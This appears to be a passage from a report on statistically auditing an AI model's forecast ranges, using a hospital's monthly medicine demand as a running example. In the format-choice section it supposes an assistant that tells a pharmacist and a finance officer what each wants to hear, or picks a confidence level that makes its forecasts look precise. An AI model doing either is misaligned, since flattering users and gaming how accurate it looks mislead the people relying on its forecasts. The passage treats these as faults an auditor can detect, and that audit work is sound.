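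Running both tests can also double the risk of a false alarm, to 10%. Halving the false-alarm limit for each test fixes this, but typically requires a quarter to a third more cases.

A single pass mark can fail too many accurate models or pass too many inaccurate ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* describes a similar test for banks. Banks estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors count how often they exceed it in 250 days. If five such days were enough to fail a model, 10.8% of accurate models would fail. If failing took seven, 37.5% of models whose estimates are exceeded on 3% of days would pass. The Basel Committee therefore uses three zones: green for up to four days, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more. In the amber zone, supervisors should ask for more information before acting. Under the same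 rule, the amber zone for 36 of the hospital's 80% intervals would start at 11 misses and the red zone at 17.

### Heavy tails and related outcomes

The 95% level loses its advantage if large errors are more common than a normal curve predicts. Suppose errors follow the heavier-tailed curve used earlier, and every interval is two-thirds as wide as it should be. Detecting this takes about 71 cases at the 50% level, 47 at 80% and 74 at 95%, by the normal approximation.

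But a model can also get the 50% interval right and the tails wrong. If the hospital's assistant assumes a normal curve and demand follows the heavier-tailed one, its 80% intervals will contain demand 76% of the time, and its 95% intervals 89% of the time. An auditor would need nearly 600 cases to detect the problem from the 80% intervals, but only about 100 from the 95% intervals. So the auditor should collect 95% intervals too, even if users see only 80% intervals.

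All these figures assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the hospital forecasts demand for 20 medicines in each of three months, giving 60 forecasts. One flu wave could push demand for many medicines above their ranges at once. With m forecasts a month and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the 60 forecasts provide about as much information as 60/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, that is about 12. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* advises against formal calibration tests in most practical settings for this reason. An auditor can reduce the problem by spreading the forecasts over more months or by counting each month as one case.

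### Each end, and the width

A test of overall coverage can fail to detect that one end of the intervals is badly placed, so the auditor should also count the outcomes above and below the intervals separately. This takes more cases. If demand exceeds the top of the 80% interval 20% of the time instead of 10%, the auditor will need 70 to 80 cases to show it.

The misses can also bunch together in time. Suppose the standard deviation of demand is 100 doses in quiet months and 250 in busy ones, with equal numbers of each, and the assistant always gives 778 to 1,222. That range contains demand in 80% of months overall, but in 97% of quiet months and only 63% of busy ones. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticized researchers for testing only overall coverage when uncertainty varied like this. Wallis (2001) expressed tests of coverage and independence as simple contingency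 tables, calculated exact probabilities for small samples, and applied the tests to the Bank of England's fan charts.

A forecaster who knows nothing specific about the coming month can still pass a calibration test, so the auditor also needs to compare the assistant with a simple baseline. For example, the hospital could use its own records to give the same range, 744 to 1,256 doses, every month. If the assistant's forecasts are calibrated and have a standard deviation of 160 doses instead of the baseline's 200, its 80% intervals will be about 410 doses wide instead of 512, and its average interval score will be 562 instead of 702 (lower is better). If the assistant can't beat the baseline's score, the hospital may as well use the range from its records.

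Coverage and the interval score can rank models differently. In QuantSightBench, GPT-5.4's intervals contained the truth slightly more often than GPT-5.1's (75.3% against 74.6%), but Qin and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score.

### Subjects and sizes

The auditor should then repeat these tests for each subject, because good results for sports could hide bad ones for health. QuantSightBench has 1,000 questions in eight subjects, from 258 on business, finance and technology to 55 on education. That would be enough to test every subject at the 80% level, but education would be 14 questions short at the 50% level. However, if an auditor runs eight independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a calibrated model has a 34% chance of failing at least one. Lowering that rate to about 0.6% per test keeps the overall risk near 5%, but each subject then needs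 more than 50 cases.

Sorting forecasts by size is trickier, because grouping them by the true answer can make coverage look low for large quantities even when the model is calibrated. Qin and Andriushchenko grouped questions this way, so this effect could explain part of the lower coverage they found for very large quantities. Suppose the hospital's assistant correctly gives an 80% interval of 744 to 1,256 every month, and the auditor looks only at months when demand passed 1,200. Demand will have exceeded 1,256 in 63% of those months, so the intervals will seem to have 37% coverage.

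*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the mistake of grouping cases by outcome can make a terrible forecaster look best. In its simulation, an "extremist" added a large constant to the best possible forecast. The extremist's average error was about four times that of the best forecaster (2.51 against 0.64), but on the largest 5% of outcomes alone, it was smaller (1.16 against 1.35). *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead. An auditor of ranges can group cases by the model's median, which is known before the outcome.

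### Checks that need no outcomes

An auditor can find some errors before actual demand is known. If the assistant gives 840 to 1,160 as a 50% interval in one conversation and the narrower 860 to 1,140 as an 80% interval in another, at least one must be wrong. The auditor should ask in separate conversations so that the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

Any probability the AI gives must also be consistent with its intervals. If the top of the 50% interval is 1,135 and the top of the 80% interval is 1,256, the chance that demand will pass 1,200 must be between 10% and 25%. An answer of 5% to a direct question about that chance would contradict the intervals.

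In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks of this kind for yes-or-no forecasts and measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. Suppose the assistant gives a 16% chance that demand will pass 1,200 and, in another conversation, a 74% chance that it won't. If it sold tickets that pay $1 if their outcome occurs, priced at 16 and 74 cents, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and be certain to receive $1.

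The size of the contradiction matters because some variation between answers is normal. For a pair of opposite events with stated probabilities p and q, the score is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero if p and q add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Probabilities of 50% and 60% would score about 0.01, and the hospital's 16% and 74% score about 0.015. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, failed this check on more than half of the question pairs.

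Forecasters that did better on the ten checks combined also tended to forecast more accurately, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85. The checks involving conditional probabilities were the most informative, while the simple check on opposite events was unreliable. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. The correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

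*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested newer models on a harder kind of consistency. If an assistant gives a 30% chance of a flu wave, a 40% chance that demand passes 1,200 with a wave, and a 5% chance without one, its overall chance of demand passing 1,200 should be 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%. Potash asked seven models for such probabilities in separate conversations. The overall chances given by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated figures by less than 2 percentage points on average.

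Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large contradictions on average. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's persisted more, and asking again wouldn't remove them. In all seven models, larger contradictions went with larger errors, so an auditor could use contradictions to find doubtful forecasts before the outcomes are known.

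Passing these checks doesn't show that a model's answers are informative. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a system could pass every check in the paper's tests by giving each option in a set of three a probability of one third. An assistant that always answers "zero to a billion" would also be consistent. The auditor should also keep the instructions to the model the same. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that its probabilities should agree across roles.

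### Comparing stated ranges with the model's other answers

An auditor can ask the AI 100 times for a single demand forecast and compare the spread of the answers with the interval it stated. If the AI says "850 to 1,150, with 80% confidence" but a fifth of its single answers fall below 700 or above 1,300, the stated interval is probably too narrow. Close agreement among the answers is less informative, because the AI may be repeating the same mistake.

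An auditor with access to the model's internal activity may not need 100 answers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* describes a small add-on program that reads the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model, and estimates seven quantiles of the number the model is about to give. On invented data like its training data, the program's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's sampled answers. On real data from unfamiliar sources, they contained 82%, or 68% when the program had trained only on invented data. The program predicts the model's answer, not the true value, and each new model needs its own program.

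Some evidence favors a model's internal signals, such as its output probabilities, over its stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found stated confidence less reliable than confidence recovered from output probabilities. But *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an exception, in which models described the spread of people's opinions better in words than through those probabilities. Internal signals can also be inconsistent with each other. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), probabilities read from models' internal states were fully coherent in at most 0.2% of cases. When a stated range differs from an internal one, the auditor still has to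 compare both with actual outcomes to find out which is better.

### Auditing the choice of format

An assistant that adapts its format to the user needs another kind of test. The auditor can write eight versions of the hospital's request, all with the same three years of records, by combining two emergency prices ($40 or $400 a dose), two people asking (a pharmacist or a finance officer), and two wordings ("How many doses should we plan for?" or "What number of doses should we plan for?").

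The price is a good reason to change the answer, so any order the assistant recommends should rise from 1,135 to 1,392 doses. The change of wording shouldn't affect the answer. Who is asking might, since a finance officer may need the mean for a budget, but the assistant should say that this is why it chose a different number. If the pharmacist gets "744 to 1,256" and the finance officer gets "up to 1,168", the assistant may be telling each of them what they want to hear.

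The forecast itself should stay the same in all eight versions. To check this, the auditor can end each conversation by asking how likely demand is to pass 1,200. The answer should always be about 16%. If it rises with the emergency price, the assistant is counting the cost of a shortage twice.

The auditor can also change the records so that demand is harder to predict, and keep everything else fixed. An 80% interval should then get wider. If the assistant switches to a 50% interval instead, it may have learned to pick the level that makes its forecasts look precise.

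Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the auditor should repeat each version many times. Suppose a format appears in 10% of answers to the pharmacist and 30% of answers to the finance officer. A two-sided 5% test needs about 62 conversations for each role to detect that difference with 80% power. The auditor can do all of this before next month's demand is known.

A well-chosen format still fails if people misunderstand it. The auditor could show pharmacists real answers, randomly assigning each pharmacist to see 50%, 80% or 95% intervals. Each pharmacist would estimate how many months in ten demand will exceed the top figure, and say whether the two figures describe a quiet month and a busy month. They would then see the prices and place an order. The auditor should score these orders by their expected cost under the assistant's full forecast, not by one month's demand. Testing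 a colleague who sees only the forwarded answer would also be useful.

### What outside auditors can see

Outsiders can do much of this through a public interface. They can log forecasts, wait for the outcomes, and vary the stakes or the wording without the company's help. Some of this work is cheap. Potash spent $1 to $70 per model to run at least 1,590 prompts on each. With an open-weight model, outsiders can also examine its internal activity and keep the same version for as long as they like.

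Outsiders auditing a closed model usually can't see its internal activity, the rewards used in training or the full instructions the company adds to each conversation. They also can't see what real users ask, so an assistant could pass an audit that asks about sports and elections but give hospitals ranges that are far too narrow. The company can also change the model during a year-long audit, so auditors need to check the version regularly and start a new count when it changes.

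The company has those conversations, but it may not know the outcomes, and users may not want outsiders to read them. It could remove personal details, pick forecasts by subject at random, and let an independent auditor find the outcomes. If the company chose the sample itself, outsiders would have to trust that it hadn't left out the forecasts that missed.
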